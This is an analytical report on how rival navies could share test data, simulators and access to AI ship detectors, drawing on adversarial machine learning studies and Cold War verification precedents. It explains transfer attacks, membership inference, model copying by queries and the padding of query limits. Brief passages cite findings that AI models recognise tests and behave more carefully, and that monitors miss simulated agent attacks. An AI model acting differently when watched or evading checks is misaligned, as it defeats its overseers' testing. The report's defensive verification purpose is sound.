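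The aviation reporting system works because people who report are safer from punishment than people who keep quiet, and because they trust the agency that receives the reports. It also helps that airlines generally don't gain from causing one another's crashes, as rival navies might. The large pool of reports also protects each pilot's identity, which would be impossible with only two contributors.

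The aviation model therefore fits better within each navy than between the two. An operator who takes control just before a drone hits a trawler may be the only person who knows how close it came. If he expects to be blamed for letting it get so close, he may not report it, and his navy will be unable to fix the fault or share the lesson.

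## Test datasets and simulation environments

A failure report describes something that went wrong, usually unexpectedly, while the rest of the data level (level 5) is material that testers prepare on purpose. A test dataset is a collection of inputs, such as ship images, each labelled with the right answer. A simulation environment is software that generates such inputs or plays out whole encounters. The software is a tool, but the ships, weapons and rules of behaviour that engineers load into it are data.

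Sharing test data could help a rival because collecting it is slow and expensive. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building *ATRNet-STAR*, a public set of airborne radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. A navy that skips haze tests because it has no hazy images could start running them within days if a rival sent it some.

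### What a test set gives away

If Navy A sent Navy B the images it uses to test its ship detector, B's analysts would use them for tests and also study them for clues about A.

| What B notices in the images | What B can infer |
|---|---|
| Railings are visible on ships two kilometres away | A's cameras are at least this good |
| 600 images show the same class of B's frigates | A particularly wants to recognise that class |
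| The same headland appears behind many ships | A's drones patrol near it |
| None of the images show ships at night | A may never have tested its detector in the dark |

The last inference is the least certain, because A may have night images that it chose not to send.

The United States has published a military test set of this kind. In the 1990s its defence research agencies released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types. Nine are Soviet designs and the tenth is an American bulldozer, which made it clear what the radar was meant to find. The files also show that the radar could distinguish details about 30 centimetres apart, though probably neither fact surprised Russia much.

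The background of an image can reveal information its owner did not expect to share. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network to identify it from what remained. The network was right 73.3 percent of the time on MSTAR, where guessing would have given 10 percent, and 63.3 percent of the time on ATRNet-STAR, where guessing would have given 2.5 percent. It had learned to tell apart the patches of ground around the vehicles. Similarly, if A's censors covered every ship in a set of images, the backgrounds could still show B where A had been looking.

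This also means a good score may not show that a model recognises the vehicles. When Shaya trained a network on two simple kinds of scene in ATRNet-STAR, it scored 96.8 percent on other images from those scenes but 22.8 percent on new scenes. A network given only the vehicles scored higher on the new scenes, at 30.8 percent.

Gaps in a dataset can reveal where a network trained on it is weak. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles from some vertical viewing angles and tested them at others, keeping the number of training images constant. Networks trained and tested at the same angle scored 83 to 89 percent. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and to 26 percent at 45 degrees. Accuracy was even lower for a vehicle type when it was one of only a few without training images at the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, it was 9 percent for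 such types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at that angle. The network mostly mistook them for types it had seen at that angle.

These gaps were in training images, and a navy may train its detector on conditions that its test set lacks. But if A's test set has no images of ships seen from above, A hasn't used that set to check how its detector handles that view, and B would have a reason to try that angle.

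### What a simulator adds

Unlike a photograph, which records what happened, a simulator needs rules for what would happen. To simulate a meeting between A's drone and B's frigate, A's engineers have to specify how far the drone can see, when it turns back, how the frigate manoeuvres and how far its guns reach. B could therefore use the simulator's files to learn A's tactics and what A believes about B's weapons.

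Suppose the files list the range of the frigate's guns as 12 kilometres when it is actually 18. B learns that A's operators may send drones within range, thinking they are safe. If the files contain a correct figure that B has kept secret, B will start looking for a spy, and A will lose its source as well as its simulator.

The same assumptions may also be worth correcting. If A's engineers assume that B's captains fire at any drone within one kilometre, but B's rule is to warn the drone first, they may program A's drones to react too early. The navies could discuss that rule without exchanging the simulator. They could also share a simple simulation of peacetime encounters that leaves out weapons and includes only the speeds, distances and turning rules that both sides can observe.

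Engineers can separate a simulator's physics from its sensitive contents. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) in France used two programs that simulate radar images. The programs need three-dimensional models of the vehicles, the properties of their materials, and a description of the radar's resolution and noise. The researchers took the vehicle models from the Internet and chose settings to match the MSTAR radar. A could share a camera simulator with equally ordinary contents.

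A digital twin, a simulation that closely copies a particular system, is the riskiest kind of simulation to share. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* calls for test plans to specify how faithful simulations, including any digital twins, must be. A closer copy is usually better for testing, but a navy that shares a twin of its drone reveals almost as much as if it shared the drone itself, and B could run the twin thousands of times overnight.

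### Building a stand-in for a rival's model

B can also use A's images to train its own detector that behaves somewhat like A's. B could then look for disguises that fool this stand-in and hope they fool A's detector too.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured how often adversarial inputs carry over in this way. The study used nine attacks, two public image collections (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against such attacks. The attacker made each altered image with a stand-in model, without using the target model. Building a stand-in normally requires training data similar to the target's.

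| Share of images the target got wrong | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended target, unaltered images | 6% | 24% |
| Undefended target, attack made with undefended stand-ins | 77% | 57% |
| Defended target, unaltered images | 12% | 28% |
| Defended target, attack made with undefended stand-ins | 15% | 30% |
| Defended target, attack made with a typical defended stand-in | 21% | 33% |

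The attack figures are averages over all nine methods. Attacks carried over very well to undefended models and much less well to defended ones, though the defended models made more mistakes on ordinary images. The experiments used tiny digital changes to pictures, whereas B would have to put its changes on a real hull, where spray, distance and changing light might spoil them. The figures therefore probably overstate the danger at sea.

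Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether revealing that a model has defences helps an attacker, who can then choose a matching stand-in. Disclosure helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, but never by much more than one percentage point. So A would risk little by telling B that it trains its detectors to resist adversarial inputs. Sharing the training images would help an attacker much more.

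B might instead try to infer A's images from A's model, for example after recovering a lost drone. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a candidate image tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the image and some without, and checks which group's outputs on the image are closer to the target model's.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the strongest such attacks on four datasets, training 256 comparison models for each set-up. When allowed to wrongly flag one in a thousand images outside the training set, the attack found 10.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images if the model had largely memorised them. Standard precautions against memorising cut this to 2.7 percent, and starting from a model already trained on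 other images reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Even those results assume that the attacker can set the threshold using the target's own training data. A more realistic test used a stricter threshold and a set of candidates in which one in ten was a training image. Against the best-protected model, about 71 percent of the images the attack flagged were training images, so B would often be wrong about a particular photograph.

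The attack is also weak on language models under normal training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to test it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored below 0.7 in typical conditions. For one small model, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they halved the training data and showed the model each example twice.

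These attacks can confirm that a model was trained on an image the attacker already has, but they don't recover an unknown collection. In both studies, the attacker also had plenty of data resembling the target's. If A shared its images, it would give B such data.

### Ten thousand ship images

A can keep its images at home and share only its results, but those can also be sensitive. Suppose A tests its detector on 10,000 images, with these results:

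| Conditions | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,760 | 97% |
| Hazy | 2,000 | 1,220 | 61% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,980 | 89.8% |

If A releases only the total, B learns that A has a fairly good detector. The detector's weakness in haze stays hidden, but B's engineers don't learn what to test.

If A releases the whole table, B's engineers will want to know whether their own detector has the same problem. B's captains will also see when to attack, because A's detector gets 39 percent of hazy images wrong but only 3 percent of clear ones. B would already have expected haze to cause trouble, but without the table it would not have known how much.

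A could give away the hazy score without meaning to. If A publishes the total and mentions that a fifth of the images were hazy, B needs only a good guess at the accuracy in clear weather. With a guess of 97 percent, B can calculate:

(0.898 − 0.8 × 0.97) / 0.2 = 0.61

So A should not publish both the total and the mix of conditions. An officer who clears each number separately might miss this.

A third choice is to advise B to score hazy images separately, without sharing any results. This shares only a method (level 3) and keeps most of the lesson. It is somewhat less persuasive, because an engineer asking for money to test in haze would like to show her admiral a fall from 97 percent to 61. She could instead cite published research, such as Shaya's fall from 96.8 percent to 22.8 in new surroundings, which is at least as alarming and does not expose anyone's drones.

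Sharing the 97 percent figure carries its own risk, since B may respond to A's success by hurrying. Guest and Williams note that formal models of technology races differ on whether disclosure makes the races more dangerous. It does in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that it does only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Both models rest on strong assumptions, so A can't rely on either to predict B's reaction.

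### When a shared test stops working

Once B has A's test images, it can train on them. Bucknall and colleagues mention a concern that overlap between training and test data artificially raises scores. Suppose B's detector also labels 61 percent of hazy images correctly. B then trains it on A's 2,000 hazy images, and it labels 99 percent of those correctly. On new hazy images, it may still score little better than 61 percent. If B reports the 99 percent to A, A could wrongly conclude that B's drone has become much safer.

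B could get an inflated test score without intending to cheat. Shaya warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, so a random split can put near copies in both the training and the test set. Frames from a ship video cause the same problem. The navies would do better to split images by voyage or location, so that a detector can't pass by memorising how a particular ship looked on one occasion.

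State A could release 2,000 images for practice and keep 8,000 hidden for the real test. But someone would then have to run State B's detector on the hidden images, which requires either access to the detector or a way to run tests without revealing the data. If B receives the hidden images to run the test itself, A can use them as a hidden test only once.

Membership inference could also help A detect whether B had trained on the test images. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the attack would flag about 2 of 2,000 images by chance. If B had trained on all 2,000 and the attack detected 0.5 percent of them, it would flag about 10. That many flags would be suspicious, even though the attack provides little evidence about any single image. A would still need to query B's detector directly, and the results of Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the number of false alarms would be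 hard to predict.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that current models often recognise that they are being tested. An AI agent, such as one that helps a commander plan patrols, may therefore behave more carefully in a test than in real use. If the navies share a set of test scenarios and the text ends up in training data, models will probably recognise those scenarios more easily. A ship detector that only draws boxes doesn't have this problem, but it can still memorise the answers.

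### Making the data safer to share

A's most obvious option is to replace its real images with synthetic ones. Camus and colleagues tried a version of this for training, using only simulated images to build recognition models that they then tested on the real MSTAR images. Accuracy was 80.6 percent with one simulator, 86.4 percent with a second, and 87.9 percent with both. The vehicle models, materials and learning method were the same, so the gap between the simulators came from how each simplifies the physics.

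In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring variation in the ground around a vehicle in simulated training images could lower recognition accuracy by more than four percentage points. They then simulated 30 ground surfaces for each of 21,600 images and reached 87 percent accuracy. Generating all 648,000 images took less than four hours, so getting the details right is now harder than producing enough images. Camus and colleagues note that other researchers had reached almost 95 percent with simulated images carefully matched to the real vehicles, but similar methods fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable scenario.

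This is a problem for a navy that wants to remove its secrets, because the details that make simulated images realistic include the target's exact shape and the sensor's behaviour, which A wants to hide. Generic ships and a generic camera would still be enough to reveal a large weakness, such as a sharp drop in performance in haze, but they wouldn't give a trustworthy accident rate. The researchers at the French defence ministry and its contractor think real measurements are more useful for adjusting simulators and checking finished models than for training. Synthetic data may therefore replace real data in training well before it can in testing.

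How a test is generated can greatly change its result. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitoring software missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful simulated attacks by AI agents, depending on how the testers produced the attacks.

Public imagery avoids most of the leakage, because B could have found it anyway. A's choice of pictures might still hint at what worries it, but A can hide this by including a wide range of conditions. A bigger drawback is that either navy may already have trained its detector on the pictures. Public photographs also tend to be taken from harbours, beaches and satellites, not from a small drone among the waves. Shaya's results suggest that such a change in viewing angle could matter a great deal, though they concern radar images of vehicles. Public pictures are useful for comparing two versions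 of a detector, or for finding out that it ignores ships without a wake, but they can't show how well it will work on patrol.

Data from retired systems is more realistic because military sensors recorded it from real objects. One example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of vehicles collected three decades ago. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of studies on recognising targets in radar images still rely on it. But its vehicles are centred in the image, mostly on grass, and the best models now score about 99 percent, so MSTAR results no longer give anyone a reason to delay a release.

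Images from an old sensor can show targets that are still in service, such as the T-72 tank in MSTAR. If A shares images of B's frigates from a scrapped camera, B can see how its ships look to A and which features stand out. A would do better to share images of retired ships taken with a retired sensor, though these will include fewer of the vessels its drones will meet.

Coarse results can still reveal a serious weakness. Suppose A reports its score in each condition as "above 90 percent", "70 to 90 percent" or "below 70 percent". Haze falls in the lowest band, so B learns almost as much about when to attack as it would from the exact figure. If A leaves haze out, B may guess why. If A merges haze with clear weather, it hides the weakness but also the lesson for B. Rounding can conceal a small difference between two detectors, but not a weakness large enough to be worth warning B about.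 Coarse results are therefore better for showing that A has met an agreed minimum than for helping B find a fault. Even for that purpose, A can safely agree to report them only if it expects to pass.

The most promising remedy is for the navies to build a new test set together from neutral objects, such as buoys, ferries, anchored trawlers and floating containers. ATRNet-STAR, a set of images of civilian cars, buses and trucks published by a Chinese military university, is a partial precedent. Shaya, a researcher in Arizona, used it to expose a weakness that also affects the American MSTAR set. Engineers in both countries can now learn from that finding, and neither government had to negotiate.

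A joint dataset for the strait could keep much of the realism that matters for avoiding collisions. The navies could hire a civilian boat, mount an ordinary camera at the height of a patrol drone's camera, and photograph trawlers in clear air, haze and darkness. They could record the distance, the weather and whether each vessel had a wake. Both navies could check the labels, which would address the white paper's concern for the "custody, provenance, and quality" of test data. They should keep images from some locations only for testing and include images with the vessel removed, so that a detector can't score well by recognising the background. New images each year would make memorised answers less useful.

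Some capability would still transfer. Liu and colleagues found that training on their civilian vehicles helped models learn to recognise other ground targets, so a detector that gets better at finding trawlers would probably get better at finding warships too. That may be acceptable if the drones keep hitting trawlers. But a dataset without naval vessels can't be used to test for the error Navy A fears most, that B's drone will mistake one of A's supply ships for an attacker.

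## Hands-on access to systems and tests

Navy A would have to test Navy B's detector to find out whether B's drones would mistake a supply ship for an attacker. This requires hands-on access (level 6), which can range from attending a test to receiving a copy of the model.

### Five forms of access

| What A's engineers may do | What they can establish | What B exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a trial | That the drone coped with conditions B chose | How the drone moves, and what B's test range looks like |
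| Choose the conditions | How it copes with situations B may not have rehearsed | Any failures in those situations |
| Send images to the model and read its labels | How often it makes a particular mistake | Those mistakes and, after enough queries, a rough copy of the model |
| Inspect the hardware | That a part exists, such as a separate radar that stops the engine | Cameras, antennas and computer chips |
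| Take the model home | Almost anything about how that version labels images | The whole model, for good |

State A learns little from watching state B's test, because B can pick a calm day and an easy route. A learns more if it chooses the conditions, but asking B to run the test with a motionless boat at dusk might reveal a weakness in A's own drones.

Suppose A brings 300 photographs of its supply ships, and B's model labels none of them "warship". As with the 300 trial runs without a collision, A can be fairly confident that the true error rate on such pictures is below 1 percent. But the pictures have passed through B's computer. If B kept them, it can use the 300 labelled images to train a model to detect A's supply ships.

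B worries mainly that A will copy the model's behaviour. A's engineers could record each image and the label it received, then train their own model to give the same answers. A label chosen from four types of vessel carries at most 2 bits of information, so 300 labels carry at most 600 bits. If the model also reports its confidence on a scale of a thousand steps, the limit rises to about 3,600 bits. Both amounts are tiny for a model with hundreds of millions of settings, but a million queries could reveal far more. An imperfect copy would be enough if A could use it to test disguises.

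B can therefore hide the confidence scores and cap the number of queries. It can also reject images that differ only slightly from earlier ones, since someone searching for a disguise would send many versions of the same hull. These limits are better at preventing A from copying the system than at preventing a lucky find, since A might still hit on a disguise that works on its fortieth try.

These limits no longer apply once A has the model on its own computers. A's engineers can then calculate how each small change to an image affects the answer, which is the quickest way to design adversarial inputs. B will never know what they found.

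### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other measure nuclear explosions at their test sites. They had agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) not to test any weapon with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to check compliance. American officials estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded abroad. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) cites a State Department estimate that this method could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion might be estimated at anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

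The Reagan administration wanted to measure the size of nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and a recorder tracks the wave's speed by timing electrical pulses down the remaining length and back. A bigger bomb makes a faster wave. The State Department expected an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site, although Lamb notes that seismic methods might do equally well once scientists had calibrated them there.

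The two governments agreed to try the methods on real explosions. Under the December 1987 plan, each would measure one or two blasts of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They held one test at each site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

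The visitors needed extended access to the test sites. By June, 34 American technicians were at the Soviet site, and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada during three earlier tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. Lamb, who was considering routine use of CORRTEX, expected foreign staff to spend about ten weeks at a site before each test. They would see the preparations and would have to examine the outside of the canister holding the bomb. Their cables would also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, from which an expert could learn how the bomb was designed and how well it worked.

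Engineers designed the CORRTEX recorder not to capture the pulse. Lamb suggested that the United States could require the same design for Soviet equipment in Nevada, and that either side could require metal enclosures to block stray signals. Visitors would then be able to measure the yield but not the pulse, so the host would not have to trust them to ignore it.

People disagree about the results. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive on the day of the second explosion, too soon for a careful analysis. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, who worked for Senator Edward Kennedy on a complete test ban, says the seismic estimates proved more accurate. He also calls the experiments "dilatory and largely irrelevant", a way for both weapons establishments to keep testing. He wanted the tests to stop altogether,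 so he was hardly neutral either.

The governments kept both methods. A new protocol to the treaty allowed each side to use either or both on any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could use the on-site method on two of that country's largest tests that year. The treaty took effect in December 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the joint experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

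The experiment compared ways of measuring a bomb without requiring either side to show how its bombs worked. Two navies could similarly score the same detector with their own test equipment and check whether their scores match.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

A year later, Soviet officials let American physicists put a radiation detector within a metre of a nuclear warhead. The physicists worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, rather than the US government, which argued that nobody could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, they boarded the cruiser *Slava*, which carried one nuclear-armed missile for the occasion. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990), neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a detector so close to a warhead before.

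Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the detector could identify those inside the launcher. It found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) estimated that the detector could probably have identified them from four metres away, though shielding could have hidden them.

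The visitors got around the hosts' time limit. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that they had ten minutes, enforced by a KGB officer who stood over them. He and Steve Fetter slipped in set-up and calibration periods before the "official" count and collected about 24 minutes of data. In Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History* (2026), Fetter remembers the limit as five minutes. The officer evidently couldn't tell calibration from measurement. Navy B should have its software count all of A's queries, including any that A's engineers call a warm-up.

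The Americans also learned things they hadn't been looking for, including from traces of another isotope, which showed that the Soviet Union was recycling uranium from its reactors for use in weapons. Fetter and his colleagues concluded that the data revealed no sensitive design details, but Cochran says that the Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. He was told that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the data with a library of US designs and worked out the warhead's general type. Cochran thought this harmless, but Livermore had still learned more from the same 24 minutes of data than the people who collected them. B might face the same problem if A's engineers had built enough detectors to tell from a few odd mistakes which public model B had started with.

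The hosts also revealed some of their own methods. A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead's neutrons from about 70 metres. Some months later, at the institute that ran that experiment, Cochran learned that such helicopters had been spying on American ships.

The visit went ahead only because Mikhail Gorbachev overruled Yuli Khariton, the head of one of the weapons laboratories. Its influence is hard to judge. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, but without joint verification, so nobody needed the detector. Cochran believes the demonstration mattered more politically than scientifically. It may have helped bring about the promises, but by 1991 both leaders had much bigger reasons to make them.

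### Open Skies and the certified camera

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), which governments signed in 1992, limited what observers could see by restricting their equipment. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and 3 metres for radar. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that the negotiators wanted observers to be able to identify military vehicles, but not details such as a tank's antenna.

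A camera captures finer detail from lower down. One that can separate objects 30 centimetres apart at a height of 3,000 metres can separate objects about 15 centimetres apart at 1,500 metres. The members' joint commission therefore had to agree on how to calculate a minimum height for each camera. According to *Open Skies*, a book from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), countries flew more than 350 trial missions before the treaty took effect in 2002.

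The rules also required every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so nobody could learn a secret technology by inspecting one. Covers that couldn't be opened from inside the aircraft stopped the crew from taking pictures on the way to the starting point. The aircraft could not carry equipment for collecting electronic signals. Visitors disclosed their route about 24 hours ahead, which gave the host time to cover sensitive equipment, but the host could close an area only for safety reasons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. People from both countries were on board, and both countries received the pictures.

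Russian officers feared that the Open Skies Treaty would enable espionage, but a note prepared for Russia's parliament in 2001 concluded that the treaty would benefit Russia, because its own flights would help make up for the West's better satellites. Flights continued even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Spitzer counts about 100 missions in 2017, of which Russia flew 42. A dispute between Russia and Georgia over quotas then stopped flights for most of 2018. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

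A navy could use a certified interface on the same principle as the certified camera. B would load its detector onto a sealed computer that accepts images of an agreed size, returns one of four labels without a confidence score, and stops after 300 images. Both sides could examine the computer before B loaded the detector, or they could leave it with an intermediary.

Certification can be slow, though. Aerial survey companies began switching to digital cameras around 2000, but the commission didn't agree on rules for them until 2010, and Russia certified the first such system in 2014. No navy would hold back a detector for years while diplomats discussed it, so the navies should certify the interface and let the model behind it change.

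### How governments test companies' models

Government testers already get much deeper access to commercial AI than one navy is likely to give another. Under voluntary agreements, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some companies' models before release. In late 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's o1.

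In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described this work. The testers had received models with safeguards removed, as well as early versions of the safeguards. CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them.

This works because the testers want the company to fix whatever they find, but a rival may want the flaws to remain. If A's engineers discovered that a strip of grey paint hid a missile boat from B's detector, they would have every reason not to tell B. B could protect itself by logging every image and answer, which would give it a record of each failure A saw. The institutes also have less to fear from each other, since Britain gains nothing if an American company's model fails, whereas A might win a battle if B's detector does.

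The US government has already tested a rival country's models, however. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI could run them on its own computers without asking DeepSeek or Beijing. It judged them less capable and less secure than the American models it used for comparison. Chinese engineers could use the results to fix the weaknesses, although they might also suspect the US government of promoting American products. Either navy could similarly test any ship detector that a university or company has published, but it wouldn't learn how the other's military version behaves.

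### Why one copy proves so little

Suppose B's detector passes A's test on Monday, and B installs a new version on Friday. If each weekly update has a 5 percent chance of making the model confuse supply ships with warships, the chance that none of the updates has done so is:

after 10 weeks: 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

after a year: 0.95^52 ≈ 0.07

A's result would be nearly useless by the following year, even if B had been honest. B could also have prepared a better-behaved copy for the visit. To rule this out, the navies could compute a fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on a drone that A picks at random. But B's next update would also change the fingerprint, even if B had no intent to deceive.

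Even the same model may behave differently at sea than it did during the visit. B might connect it to a worse camera, or let the drone act on less certain labels. An AI agent might also recognise the visit as a test and change its behaviour.

The nuclear treaty and Open Skies both provided for repeated access, which suits changing systems better than a single visit does. A could ask to see the test records for a few versions, chosen at random after B has released them, and to rerun some of the tests. Suppose B skips its tests for 5 of the year's 52 versions. If A checks 5 versions, the chance that it picks at least one of those is:

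1 − (47 × 46 × 45 × 44 × 43) / (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.41

With ten checks, the chance rises to about 67 percent. An official in Navy B who was tempted to skip a test would have to take that risk into account, unlike the risk from a single visit in January. But B would have to keep old versions and admit A's inspectors ten times a year, and each visit would expose a little more of the detector.

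### Current weapons or old boats?

Many officers would call any such access to a current weapon a fantasy, and they are probably right. The US Navy opposed Soviet inspections of its ships even as the Cold War was ending. In 1988, Washington and Moscow had a treaty they wanted to verify, while the United States and China have no comparable treaty on military AI. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories in the 1990s, but relations were much friendlier then.

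Detectors also pose a problem that the *Slava*'s warhead did not. A rival who learns that a detector misses grey paint can use grey paint to evade it, whereas knowing what a warhead is made of doesn't help a rival stop it from exploding.

The case is stronger for narrow demonstrations on old or civilian systems. Two rival navies could hire a survey boat, install a published ship detector and take the boat around a quiet bay. Each navy would choose half the test conditions, and each would count the detector's misses and false alarms. If one counted 12 misses and the other 19, they could agree on what counts as a miss without discussing either side's weapons.

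Paine's complaint about the nuclear experiments could also apply here. Governments might hold a demonstration, invite photographers and treat it as a substitute for testing their own drones properly. A successful demonstration in the bay would give A no reason to believe that B tests the drones it sends on patrol. However, both sides would have tried a method that either could use at home, and that might save months of argument if they ever wanted to check something more sensitive.

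The navies could also use a demonstration to test the limits on access, much as Open Skies members flew trial missions before their treaty took effect. Each side would load a harmless detector onto the sealed computer and invite the other's best engineers to try to learn more than the rules allow. If the engineers could copy the detector with 300 queries, or run another 400 by passing them off as calibration, the navies would find out before either had risked a real model.

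## The US–Russian warhead safety exchanges of the 1990s

In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons engineers helped their former enemies handle nuclear warheads more safely, while trying not to reveal how their own warheads worked. The two navies might do roughly the same for their drones. The warhead exchange is probably the best-documented of its kind, though most of the accounts come from people who took part.

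### Containers first

The collapse of the Soviet Union meant that Russia had to bring home unprecedented numbers of warheads from the other former republics and dismantle many of them. Dismantling is the most dangerous stage in a warhead's normal life, because by then its explosives have aged and its parts have corroded, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by participants from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre. In November 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at the joint test in Nevada and would soon become Russia's atomic energy minister, asked for American help. Congress paid for accident-resistant containers, bulletproof blankets to protect warheads in transit, and rail cars that let guards monitor shipments.

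The Americans could design the containers without knowing how Russian warheads worked, but they had to ask about the size of the "pits" (the cores of the warheads) and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the containers at Sandia National Laboratories, called these delicate issues in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, part of a 2016 book by Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director. In December 1992 a delegation under Rady Ilkaev, of the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, visited Sandia to review the container specifications and the results of early impact and fire tests.

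Ilkaev's group then went to Los Alamos, where he proposed unclassified talks on the safety of the warheads themselves. Paul White of Los Alamos reported this to Washington and got no answer. Sandia therefore used internal money to start its own programme in early 1993 on "surety", its term for safety and security together. David Nokes, who ran the programme, recalled that a few people in Washington were willing to approve it and nobody was willing to refuse.

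Six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg from 6 to 8 July 1993. They planned workshops on risk assessment and safe transport, and agreed that a glossary would help. One Russian asked White what to do "when you can no longer count on people" to obey the rules. Russia's economy was in crisis, and people at its laboratories had begun to worry about threats from insiders. By the end of September the two sides had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in all. The projects averaged $12,500 each, so none was likely to attract much political attention.

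### Four symposia

The laboratories then held four large meetings in about six months. Most of these details come from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994*.

| Date | Place | Main subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 1993 | Snezhinsk, Russia | Assessing risk, and describing accident conditions | More than 170 experts |
| October–November 1993 | Albuquerque, New Mexico | Containers and transport | Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians |
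| January–February 1994 | Sarov, Russia | Hazardous materials | 60 papers |
| March or April 1994 | Pleasanton, California | Safety of high explosives | Not given |

The last date is uncertain because the CISAC article says March, while a local newspaper covered the meeting on 21 April.

The newspaper's headline was "We'd love them to apply the talk to the weapons", but the organisers had ruled that out. A speaker could explain how to estimate the risk of a fire or predict what heat does to complicated equipment, but not what a fire would do to a particular warhead. Speakers could therefore share evaluation methods (level 3) but not results, much like sharing the fog test without the scores.

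The meetings also let officials see whether scientists could discuss their work without revealing secrets. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons analyst, thought the meetings had reassured his country's security staff that they could. The limits on what scientists could say were sometimes quite informal. When Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him to explain broad approaches and leave out the details.

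### What the 1994 agreement allowed

Russian officials produced a draft agreement in October 1993, and negotiators needed only three short rounds the following year. The two governments signed on 16 December 1994, and the agreement took effect on 1 June 1995. Participants call it WSSX, for Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. The text, the U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety*, covers three subjects:

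- keeping warheads and their materials safe and secure during dismantlement
- protecting warheads "through external means", such as better containers
- reviewing what had already been published about warhead design, and recommending criteria for future publications

The last subject is less obviously a matter of safety, but neither government wanted a third country or a terrorist group to learn how to build a bomb. The two navies share a similar interest, since neither would want pirates to learn how to fool a ship detector.

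The two sides could exchange only unclassified information, but the sender could mark an item as sensitive. The recipient then had to limit access to people who needed it and could not pass it to a third country without the sender's consent. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at the Sarov laboratory, described three resulting categories: information the two sides could never exchange, information they could share only with each other, and information anyone could have.

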